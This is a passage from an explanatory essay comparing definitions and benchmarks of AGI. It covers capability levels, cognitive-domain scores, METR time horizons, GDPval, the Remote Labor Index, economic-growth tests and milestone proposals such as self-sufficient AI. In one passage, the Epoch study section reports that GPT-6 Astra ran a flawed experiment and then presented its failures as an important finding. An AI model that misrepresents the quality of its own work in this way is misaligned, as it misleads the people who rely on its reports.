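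Morris and colleagues base the grid on six principles. They judge a system by what it can do, whatever process it uses, and they consider both generality and performance. They require cognitive abilities, including the ability to learn new skills, but not a robot body. They want tests to use tasks that people value, and they prefer a series of stages to a single endpoint. Finally, they focus on "potential, not deployment".

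That principle contradicts the product definition. In their view, showing that a system can do the required tasks at the required level is enough to call it AGI. They give two reasons for leaving deployment out. First, requiring it would introduce non-technical obstacles, such as laws and public attitudes. If a regulator kept a medical system out of hospitals, for example, the system would be no worse at diagnosis. Second, requiring deployment raises ethical and safety concerns. People would have to release a possibly dangerous system to find out whether it qualified. For the same reasons, they prefer definitions based on whether AI *could* replace labour to ones based on whether it has.

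Both seem to me good reasons not to require a release, but they don't make laboratory evidence any better. A company could show potential by letting a few hundred outsiders try the system on their own work under supervision. That would be far short of a product launch and much more convincing than exam questions.

*Levels of AGI* doesn't include a list of tasks. Morris and colleagues discuss what a good benchmark would need, and expect it to keep growing as people think of new tasks, but they leave building it to others. The paper's six principles alone don't determine what the levels should be. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) drew on the same principles and produced a different set of three levels, the highest of which requires a system that can improve itself without human help.

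### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* does supply the tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues test for the abilities of a well-educated adult using Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing a century of test results to see which abilities tend to go together. The paper divides cognition into ten domains, each worth 10% of the score, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

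| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that fits several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
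| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Avoid inventing a South African campaign for Napoleon | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotating it | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

These scores are for models from 2023 and 2025, so they don't measure GPT-6 Astra or its rivals. They show that progress was uneven. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics, where GPT-4 had got 4 out of 10, but neither model could store any new long-term memories. Researchers still use the ten domains, for instance in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026).

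Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of issuing a fixed set of questions, partly because a model can do well on a particular set without being able to do the task in general. They accept that, as a result, different people grading by hand may reach different totals.

### What an average can hide

A system that scored 100% in nine domains and 1% in a tenth, long-term memory storage, would average 90.1%, the same as a system that scored 90.1% in all ten. Suppose an accountant showed both systems on Monday how her firm wants its balance sheet laid out, then asked for a new one on Thursday. The second system would probably get it right. The first would have forgotten the conversation, so she would have to explain the layout again each time she wanted a balance sheet.

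*A Definition of AGI* gives a similar example to warn about its own total, and recommends publishing the score for every domain. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the scores, because strength in one domain can then make up for having nothing in another. Other ways of combining the scores penalize weak domains more. A geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores) would give the forgetful system 63%, and using only the score for its weakest domain would give it 1%. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) sets a pass mark for every family of tasks instead of calculating a total, and a system reaches a level only if it passes in all of them.

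The objection that a high average can hide a weak domain applies more to the score than to the definition. AGI requires an average of 100%, and since no domain can score above 100%, a system can reach that average only with full marks in every domain. A threshold of 90% could allow a weak domain. *Levels of AGI* is more open to the objection, because a Competent AGI needs to reach the standard only on *most* tasks, and remembering last week's instructions could be one of the exceptions.

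But 100% is a very high bar. Hendrycks and colleagues say it represents someone who has mastered everything the tests cover, which is more than a college degree implies. Many well-educated adults would fall short because they can't keep a rhythm. A system also doesn't count as AGI until it reaches 100% in the last of the ten domains, and by then it may be far beyond people in the other nine. A system with poor memory and extraordinary mathematical ability could change whole fields of research without ever counting as AGI.

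Hendrycks and colleagues answer that AGI was never meant to cover every important kind of AI. They define several others separately, including AI that could engineer a pandemic and AI that could attack critical infrastructure, and say that these may come before or after AGI. Morris and colleagues make the related point that a system could be dangerous at a fairly low overall level if it became expert in chemical engineering before it was any good at ethical reasoning.

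### Capability measured in working time

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed at a given rate. A 50% horizon of four hours means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert four hours. The model itself may finish much sooner.

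METR (2026) describes a set of about 230 tasks. Each has a human completion time, which comes either from people who did the task or from an estimate. A model usually attempts each task eight times, and each attempt passes or fails. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR then fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. In its simplest form the curve is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

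where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls away on longer tasks. When t equals h, p is one half. If b were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of less than seven hours, so the success rate matters a good deal to anyone who wants to rely on the model.

In March 2025, the longest time horizon was around an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached a horizon of about 27 hours by November 2026, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

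The trend is more secure than the individual figures. Before METR added the harder tasks, the old ones were nearly too easy to measure the best models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. The human times are another source of error. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible systematic errors in them could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and accounting for the failures raised the horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

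Equal steps on the time-horizon scale may not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 26 AIs and 228 tasks and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR doesn't offer the time horizon as a definition of AGI, and its tasks are mostly about software. Models do worse where success is harder to check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's scale are 33 times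 as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. His estimates convert scores from a different index into METR's units, so part of the gap could come from the conversion. Even so, a gap that large is a good reason not to treat a 27-hour horizon as three days of any office worker's job.

### Which people, and which tasks?

"Human level" means something different in each of these measures. *Levels of AGI* compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so for writing English it counts only people who are fluent and literate in English. *A Definition of AGI* uses a single hypothetical well-educated person who is good at everything on its list. METR measures how long experts take to complete tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a newer Google DeepMind framework (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), would use a demographically representative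 sample of people, according to a machine-written summary by Endigest. A system might draft contracts better than nearly everyone in such a sample but worse than most lawyers.

The task lists differ too. Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris and Legg, also list ten abilities, but theirs include attention, social cognition and metacognition, which is awareness of one's own thinking. Their list has no separate entries for mathematics, general knowledge or speed, which make up 30% of Hendrycks and colleagues' score. The new framework still lacks some of its tests. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public contest to build some of the missing ones.

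Defenders of these lists can fairly say that somebody has to choose what to include, and that some ways of choosing are better than others. Aguilera Briones credits Hendrycks and colleagues with borrowing a structure that psychologists developed before the debate about AGI, since nobody can quietly drop a domain after seeing a model fail it. Aguilera Briones wants people to disclose the later decisions about how to adapt the tests for machines and how much weight to give each domain. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that other weights would be reasonable.

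A deeper worry is that the theory groups abilities by how they vary among human test-takers, and the same groups may not make sense for a machine. Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid this sort of human-centred test. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only example of general intelligence available. That is a decent reason to start with human abilities when defining only human-level AI, but it is less persuasive when defining intelligence in general.

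### How much help may a system have?

METR tests models inside a harness, and most of them get the same one. Hendrycks and colleagues are much warier of such aids, and *A Definition of AGI* calls some of them "capability contortions". For example, a programmer can make up for a model's failure to remember a codebase by putting all of it into the input each time, and a search tool can make up for unreliable recall. They think these workarounds create a brittle illusion of generality. Long inputs are expensive, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect this workaround to fail on jobs that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

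This is an odd position for a definition based on what a system can do. Suppose the forgetful system keeps a file of notes and lays out the balance sheet correctly every week for a year. The accountant would be satisfied, and the notes would seem to count under the rule in *Levels of AGI* about ignoring processes. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that workarounds break down on long jobs, a test with long jobs would reveal it, and there would be no need to rule out the notes in advance. Their approach is more useful for helping developers find out why a system fails.

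Even if a definition allows a harness, testers still have to choose one, and the two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra show how much that choice can matter. A failed test shows only that the model couldn't do the task with the tools it had at the time. Someone may later build better tools for the same model. It is therefore easier to show that a system has crossed a capability threshold than to show that it hasn't.

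The usual remedy is to include the test conditions in the threshold, for example by requiring the same harness for every task, no human hints, and a fixed limit on time and money. Two testers could then expect to get the same result. But a system that fails under these conditions might pass with a larger budget, so whoever writes them also has to decide how much a developer may spend before a capability no longer counts.

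## Can AGI be defined by the work it could take over?

There are two good reasons to look to the labour market for a definition of AGI. Paid work sets a natural limit on what a system may spend, because an employer won't normally pay more for a machine than a person would charge for the same job. Customers and managers also decide every day whether work is good enough. The best-known attempt at such a definition is still the Charter's "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but nearly every word of it needs interpreting.

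### The Charter definition, phrase by phrase

OpenAI's definition requires AGI to be "highly autonomous" but doesn't specify how much supervision is too much. An AI that prepares a company's monthly accounts and hands them over for a final check is surely autonomous enough, since managers check human accountants' work too, but one that needs correcting every ten minutes isn't. The amount of supervision matters because an AI that does good work only while an expert watches may save the expert very little time.

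The word "systems" could mean that each system must do most kinds of work, or that a large collection of systems could do so together, with one for tax returns and another for X-rays. Few people would call such a collection generally intelligent.

A system can "outperform" the average worker and still be worse than the person a customer would hire. It is also unclear whether performance includes price. Fortune's *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks* (2026) reported MIT data in which AI's work on workplace tasks was mostly just "minimally sufficient". An employer might accept such work at a twentieth of the price, in which case AI would have replaced people without doing the job better than they did.

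"Most" presumably means more than half, though the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, recalls with some doubt that OpenAI once suggested 80%. The share could be of tasks, jobs, hours or wages, and these measures can give different answers.

"Economically valuable work" includes plumbing and nursing, so read literally, it requires AGI to have robots. The phrase normally excludes looking after your own children, although a nanny is paid for much the same work. The definition also depends on which year's work it covers. In 1800 most American workers farmed, and machines now do most of what they did. If tractors and combine harvesters had been autonomous, they might have met a definition based on the work of 1800. Nobody thinks of them as AGI, because people moved on to other work. A definition based on current jobs has the opposite problem, because its threshold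 changes whenever people change jobs.

### Work AI could do, could do more cheaply, or already does

Suppose a manufacturer pays translators $500 for each instruction manual. In 2030 an AI can produce slightly better translations for $800, including the cost of checking them. It could do the work, but the manufacturer has little reason to use it. In 2032 the price drops to $50, so AI could do the work more cheaply than people. But the manufacturer has a contract with a translation agency, and AI doesn't take over the work until 2035.

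A definition of AGI based on work could require that AI be able to do the work, that it be able to do the work more cheaply than people, or that it has already taken the work over. The first test is close to a capability threshold. The second depends partly on wages, so the same AI might qualify in Zurich, where wages are higher, but not in Dhaka. The third depends on products and how widely they are adopted. The Charter's word "outperform" fits the first test best, or the second if price counts as performance.

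OpenAI's own researchers have mostly tried to measure what AI could do. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of AI's economic importance before it was widely used, because figures on adoption and growth arrive late.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, also measure whether AI could do work more cheaply. They take a fixed bundle of freelance projects and find the cheapest successful way of doing each one, with either a person or an AI. The percentage this saves on the whole bundle is called "autoflation":

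autoflation = 1 − (cost using the cheapest successful method for each project ÷ cost using people for all of them)

If an AI fails a project, its cost counts as infinite, so the human price is used. Imagine three projects for which people charge $200, $600 and $1,200, a total of $2,000. An AI completes the first for $50 and the second for $700, but fails the third. Although it can do two of the three projects, the cheapest option is to use it only for the first and pay people for the others. That costs $1,850, so autoflation is only 7.5%.

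### When 60% of tasks is 40% of wages

Suppose an economy has 100 kinds of task, each taking up the same number of hours, and employers pay $100 billion a year in wages. AI outperforms people at 60 of the tasks, but these are worse paid and account for only $40 billion of the wages. AI meets the Charter definition if work is measured by task count, because it outperforms people at 60% of the work, but not if work is measured by wages, because the share is then only 40%.

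Now suppose AI takes over the 60 tasks and competition cuts their price by three-quarters. Nobody earns wages from them any more, so the closest equivalent to the wage figure is their share of buyers' total spending on work. That share depends on what buyers do with the savings.

| What happens | Spending on the 60 automated tasks | Spending on the other 40 | Automated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price falls | $40 billion | $60 billion | 40% |
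| Buyers want the same amount of everything | $10 billion | $60 billion | 14% |
| Buyers spend all their savings on human work | $10 billion | $90 billion | 10% |
| Buyers want ten times as much automated work | $100 billion | $60 billion | 63% |

AI's abilities are the same in every row, but it falls further short of the definition when the price of its output falls, unless buyers want far more of that output. When machines made farming cheaper, for example, people didn't eat proportionally more, and farming shrank to a small part of rich economies. AI could therefore become very cheap and widely used while "most economically valuable work", measured at current prices, remained work it couldn't do.

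One way around this is to value every task at the wages of a fixed year, much as Autoflation uses the prices people charged for the original projects. The figure in the example would then stay at 40% until AI could do more tasks. But the chosen year would slowly go out of date, as 1800 did.

Falling prices also increase the amount of work that AI could do more cheaply than people. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. The best models are still expensive, though. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* gives costs per task from about $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Flash to more than $31 for Claude Fable 5. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, say that the newer Fable 5.2 is already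 too expensive to be worth using for many tasks.

### What happens when AI tries real work

GDPval covers the widest range of occupations. Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each, they picked the mostly digital occupations with the highest total earnings, 44 in all, which together earn $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote from a price list while following World Health Organization standards.

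For 220 of these tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared an AI's work with a human expert's. They didn't know which was which, although an AI's style sometimes gave it away. In the first results, in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of the comparisons. By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

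That 74% consisted of 60% wins and 14% ties. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting scored 71%, but won only 50% of the time. If "outperform" means doing better, not just as well, GPT-5.2 hadn't outperformed the experts at most of the work, even on this test. Some verdicts were also matters of taste, since human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

AI scored much lower on the Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Most of its 240 projects are jobs that freelancers had already done, such as animated advertisements, 3D product models and architectural plans. The projects took 29 hours and cost about $630 on average, though half cost $200 or less. Human graders compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether "a reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. The AI passes if its work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

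In October 2025 the best AI agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Better models probably account for much of the rise, but the harness also improved. The original tests allowed an hour per project and provided little relevant software. The July tests allowed up to 24 hours and provided more than 30 professional programs, plus a second AI agent that critiqued the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out.

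Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project. Clients had paid people $200 or less for many of the projects, so some of its successes may have saved little or no money. The automation rate counts those successes in full, which is a good reason to report autoflation beside it.

The work is also hard to judge. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. A grader had to open the 3D file to notice. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, the judge passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects, nearly three times the 6.3% that human graders passed.

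Epoch AI, a research group, has tested models on its own employees' work. The October round had 11 tasks, including designing graphics, building interactive data tools and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Each model received roughly the information a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

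In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

The October leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%, which means that their work met 65% of the requirements on the graders' checklists, not that they could do 65% of the jobs at Epoch. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a small experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models, giving them so little room to answer that 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An experiment like that could meet many of the checklist requirements and still be useless.

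Epoch now partly automates one simple chart-making task. Hong and colleagues dropped it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt. The other tasks still need a person to find and fix the mistakes.

### Why the scores are so far apart

In February 2026 the top score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, so the improvement in AI between these tests doesn't explain the gap.

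Much of the difference comes from the kind of work. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, and the results are usually office documents. The freelance projects call for video, music and 3D design, which are harder for current models. The projects also take people about four times as long on average, but length may matter less than it seems. METR's time horizons are based on the assumption that AI succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer. The Center for AI Safety found no such pattern in its projects. Models finished some digital art in minutes but couldn't do some jobs that take people much less time than the art does, such as transcribing music.

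The tests also differ in how much information they give the AI. A GDPval prompt contains everything the AI needs to know about the job, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that removing some of it made models do worse. An employee often has to work out what the boss wants, which files matter and whom to ask. Epoch's test includes more of this, though the models tested still couldn't ask a colleague for help.

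The result also depends on how the work is scored. Suppose a job has ten requirements, and an AI has a 90% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It will score 90% on an average checklist, but a client who needs all ten will be satisfied only 35% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). The benchmark that The Decoder describes shows a similar gap, since Fable 5 led the field but fully solved only 3% of the tasks.

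None of these percentages estimates how much of the economy's work AI could do. All three tests leave out physical work, and GDPval also leaves out work that depends on conversations with other people or on a company's private software. The Remote Labor Index and Epoch's study come closer to testing for "highly autonomous" AI, because they measure whether the AI's work would satisfy a client or an employer without a person fixing it. GDPval is better evidence of how useful AI could be to an expert who checks its output. Brand and Burnham expect that even AI with very high scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index would change jobs more than eliminate them, with people spending less time producing work and more time delegating and checking it.

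### A million dollars, or 10% growth

Another approach is to test for an economic result instead of a list of tasks. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now leads Microsoft's AI division, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. The AI would have to find out what people wanted, design a product, negotiate with a manufacturer and advertise. Suleyman called a system that could do this "artificial capable intelligence". He expected it to come before AGI, so he wasn't offering a definition of AGI.

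One advantage of the test is that the AI can't pass by writing a plausible business plan, because customers have to buy something. Another is that the AI has to spend months planning, dealing with other people and recovering from mistakes, which the work benchmarks barely test.

But a single success could be luck. If the rules allowed it, an AI could stake all $100,000 on a fair bet with a one-in-ten chance of a tenfold return, and about ten out of a hundred copies would reach $1 million. Repeated trials would expose the gambling, but the test would still have other weaknesses. A system built only to run online shops might pass every time and be unable to do other work, while one that could do most office jobs might fail because the market was crowded or because it refused to mislead customers. Most people would fail too, which makes the test a strange standard for human-level ability.

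Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, dismissed AGI milestones as benchmark hacking and said that the real benchmark would be a world economy growing at 10%. The world economy normally grows at about 3% a year. At 10%, it would double in just over seven years instead of a little over 23. Nadella had an interest in setting a demanding test, because Microsoft stood to lose some of its rights if OpenAI reached AGI.

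Nobody could pass Nadella's test with a clever demonstration, but the result depends heavily on how fast AI spreads. Suppose AI takes over work that accounts for 60% of wages, at almost no cost, and everyone who did that work moves into the remaining 40% with no loss of skill. Two and a half times as many people would then be doing the work that AI can't do, so output could rise to about two and a half times its old level. That would add about 9.6 percentage points to annual growth if the change took 10 years, or about 4.7 if it took 20. With ordinary growth of 3% on top, only the 10-year change would pass the test.

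These assumptions ignore the possibility that AI could speed up scientific research and raise growth much further, or that a shortage of electricity or factories could hold growth back. Growth can also have causes other than AGI. China's economy grew at nearly 10% a year for three decades from the late 1970s. The world economy as a whole has never grown that fast for that long, so the test would probably not give a false positive, but it might not detect AGI until decades after it arrives.

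### Is work the right thing to measure?

Reuters asks how anyone could apply the Charter definition if laws or ethical worries slowed the use of AI. Suppose AI designs safer bridges than human engineers, but the law requires a licensed engineer to approve every design. If AGI is defined by the work AI has taken over, a change in the law could make the same AI count as AGI. A definition based on the work AI could do avoids this problem for the calculations, but leaves open whether AI could also do the approval. If taking responsibility for the bridge is part of the engineer's work, AI can't do the whole job, however good its designs are.

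Reuters also points out that the economic value of many jobs is hard to define. Wages are the usual measure, but they depend on licensing, bargaining power and how many people want the job, as well as on what the work is worth to others. Patwardhan and colleagues valued each GDPval task by multiplying the time it takes by the occupation's median hourly wage. This method is sensible and easy to check, but it gives an hour of a badly paid nurse's work less weight than an hour of a well-paid banker's.

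Kan and colleagues criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of GDP. They expect AI's effects to be concentrated in a few fields, so their own benchmark covers chip design, biology and cybersecurity and leaves out government and real estate. That selection makes sense for finding out where the newest models matter most, but it would be a mistake in a test of the Charter definition, because government office work is economically valuable even if a cheaper model can do it.

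Marcus objects to the economic approach as a retreat from what researchers used to mean by AGI, which he describes as intelligence that is "flexible and general", with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to ours. He argues that AI could replace every job through a long series of separate systems that each did one thing. That would be impressive, but none of the systems would be general. He is more dismissive of the $100 billion profit test, which he thinks the iPhone passed long ago.

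His argument works against the reading of "systems" that allows a collection of specialists. It is weaker if a single system has to do most of the work, because jobs are full of unfamiliar problems that take a good deal of flexibility to handle. The economic bar can also be higher than the cognitive one. A system could match a well-educated person on every cognitive test and still fail the Charter definition because it couldn't fix a pipe or lift a patient.

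Supporters of the economic definition can reply that most people care mainly about the work AI can do. A bookkeeper wants to know whether AI will take over bookkeeping and when it will be cheap enough, and is less interested in whether it also has a flexible intellect. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the computer scientist Ben Recht says he doesn't think it matters whether today's models are generally intelligent. The article suggests that cost per task may matter much more. For example, OpenAI's o3 cost about $30 per puzzle on one reasoning test in an efficient mode and about $3,000 in a more thorough one. Few employers would pay the higher price for an answer that an ordinary person could give in minutes.

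The reply is persuasive about what to measure, and even Marcus accepts that replacing most human work would matter economically and socially. It is less persuasive about where to put the threshold. OpenAI's Charter predicts that AI will have a "broad societal impact before AGI". If AI took over even a tenth of paid work within a few years, millions of people would need new jobs, and a government that waited until AI had taken over most work would be much too late to help them.

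## Is there any single point at which AGI arrives?

Every definition so far ties the arrival of AGI to one moment, such as a release, a test result or a change in the labour market. In May 2025, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor argued that no single moment marks its arrival. Their essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, appeared in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, soon after OpenAI released o3, a model that could search the web and use other tools as it reasoned. Some prominent commentators thought o3 was AGI, while others saw only a small improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor saw this disagreement as a clue, because anything as momentous as AGI is supposed to be should be obvious once built.

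Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. A working bomb was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because nobody could mistake the explosion and the bomb quickly changed the war and world politics. They expect AGI to be hard to observe and to have no immediate effect.

### Why a declaration might change nothing

Narayanan and Kapoor think a later version of o3 would arguably meet some definitions of AGI if it kept the same design but could always find the right web page and download and run any program it needed. If you asked it to play chess, it would download a chess engine and beat everyone, although language models are mediocre players by themselves. But this system wouldn't differ in kind from o3, because building it would take only better engineering and more training, and it still couldn't learn a new skill from experience without retraining.

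The example shows that a system could meet a definition of AGI without any sudden jump in what AI can do, but it doesn't rule out gradual progress having sudden effects. A plane gathers speed smoothly along a runway and still leaves the ground at a particular moment. So the argument also needs the premise that the economy has no similar threshold, where a small gain in AI capability would cause a sudden change.

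Narayanan and Kapoor believe this because they think AI affects the economy only when people use it. First somebody has to build products, train workers, reorganise firms and change laws, which they expect to take decades. In a keynote in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said this framework holds unless there is a future discontinuity.

Narayanan's main example is electricity. In a steam-powered factory, belts and gears carried power from one huge engine to all the machines. When electricity arrived, owners tried replacing the steam boiler with an electric generator, and it didn't work. It took 40 years to develop a better approach, which was to send power wherever it was needed and rearrange the factory around the assembly line. That also required new ways of hiring and training workers, and new labour laws. He thinks programming is at the start of a similar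 process. He estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work, and AI hasn't reduced the time spent deciding what to build or taking responsibility for the result.

The essay also separates capability (what a system can do when given a task) from power (what it can change in the world). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes "powerful AI" as able to prove unsolved theorems, but also as ordering materials and directing experiments. Proving theorems is a capability, while ordering materials also requires a budget, which people can refuse to give the AI however capable it is. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to keep AI under supervision because careless deployment is bad for them, with regulation where that incentive isn't enough. Their forecast of how companies will behave under competition could be wrong even though the distinction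 is sound.

If a system's effects depend on products, laws and permissions that don't exist yet, nobody can tell from the system alone whether it will transform anything. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people could identify AGI only in hindsight, and that a company's announcement of AGI is not a reason to act.

Suppose a company announces that its new model is AGI. A law firm considering the model still has to find out whether it invents court cases, whether the firm may enter clients' files into it, and who is liable for its mistakes. The firm would need to ask the same questions about any new model, so the announcement doesn't change what the firm should do.

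Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to help useful and safe AI spread, and to stop racing towards a particular system. American chip export controls might keep China a few months further behind, but they think that lead matters little if the benefits take decades to arrive.

### Products matter, but there are too many of them

Parts of this argument support the product definition and are close to Kilpatrick's view. Narayanan points out that people use electrical appliances rather than electricity itself, and that language models became so influential in programming because of coding agents.

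But Narayanan and Kapoor have good reasons not to date AGI to a release. In their account, most of the adoption and reorganisation happens after a release. There is also no single product to wait for, because making AI useful takes different work in each field. In 2025, programmers already had helpful AI tools, but nobody had released a useful agent for booking travel, a task most people find easy. If useful products reach law, medicine and accounting many years apart, the product definition gives a different date for each.

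By July 2026 Narayanan agreed that AGI was already here in one sense. He thought existing models could transform the economy without improving, as people gradually removed the obstacles to using them. He had become much more confident about the eventual effect since 2025, when he and Kapoor said that even a long-term transformation was uncertain. He still gave no date for AGI's arrival, because he expected the change to take a couple of decades and didn't think any further capability milestone would set it off.

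### Who gains from a vague word?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to announce AGI anyway, since an announcement could support their valuations and attract customers and staff. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), sociologist Alex Hanna and linguist Emily Bender, both long-standing critics of the AI industry, go further and argue that the term's vagueness benefits the people who use it. They say the term lets technology executives promise endless abundance, collect billions in private and public money, and avoid accountability.

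Hanna and Bender report, for example, that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said AI's carbon emissions needn't worry us because AGI will solve climate change. The emissions are happening now, and it is hard to hold anyone to a promise about AGI when nobody has specified what AGI is. Hanna and Bender also think that promises of AGI helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the US House of Representatives had just passed. That is harder to establish, because legislators could have had other reasons, such as sparing companies 50 sets of rules.

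A precise definition can serve someone's interests too. Two companies chose the $100 billion profit test, which was very precise, for their own purposes. Hanna and Bender also describe chatbots as programs that are good at one thing, predicting words, which is a poor description of systems that now run experiments and find security flaws. But their argument about vagueness doesn't depend on that description, because someone could think AI is extremely capable and still want Schmidt to say which system will fix the climate, and when.

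### Naming the change you expect

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thinks the term AGI used to be helpful. In a 2026 post, she compares it to a fuzzy cloud. When the best AI could only filter spam or read zip codes, people could point towards the cloud and everyone knew roughly which direction they meant. Today's systems are inside it. They meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others' because AI has improved very unevenly. If it had progressed smoothly from a preschooler's level to a PhD graduate's, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time.

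The confusion can be hard to notice. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Ajeya Cotra of METR described a panel discussion in which people seemed to expect AI to match the best human experts at everything within five years. Eight of the ten people there also thought AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. Both forecasts could be right if AI is adopted slowly. But when Cotra pressed some of them, they didn't mention slow adoption, and said that we more or less have AGI already.

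Toner suggests that anyone who expects AI to cause a dramatic change should name the milestone that would cause it. She offers four:

| Milestone | Why it would matter |
|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research and development | AI could improve itself faster and faster |
| AI as adaptable as people | Huge numbers of jobs could disappear for good |
| Self-sufficient AI | AI could do without people entirely |
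| AI that is conscious or has moral status | People should treat it very differently |

This is a clear improvement, because each milestone comes with a reason to care about it, and AI could reach one without reaching the others. But some of them, such as consciousness, have no agreed test and so are no easier to test for than AGI. Narayanan points out that "automated AI research" is ambiguous too. It could mean a model that tries many small changes to its own design and keeps the ones that work, which researchers have long done with ordinary software. Or it could mean replacing the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers.

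### If everyone dropped dead

Cotra (2026) had already defined one of Toner's milestones more exactly. In *Self-sufficient AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, she proposed watching for an AI population that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. She was responding to a claim that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition of AGI. She disagreed, partly because the model couldn't yet run a profitable vending machine, but she thought a clearer milestone would be more useful than arguing about the word.

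Her test is to imagine that every human suddenly dies. The AIs would have to keep the power stations running and repair the buildings that house their chips. To make more copies of themselves, they would eventually have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build more power stations, using robots for all the physical work.

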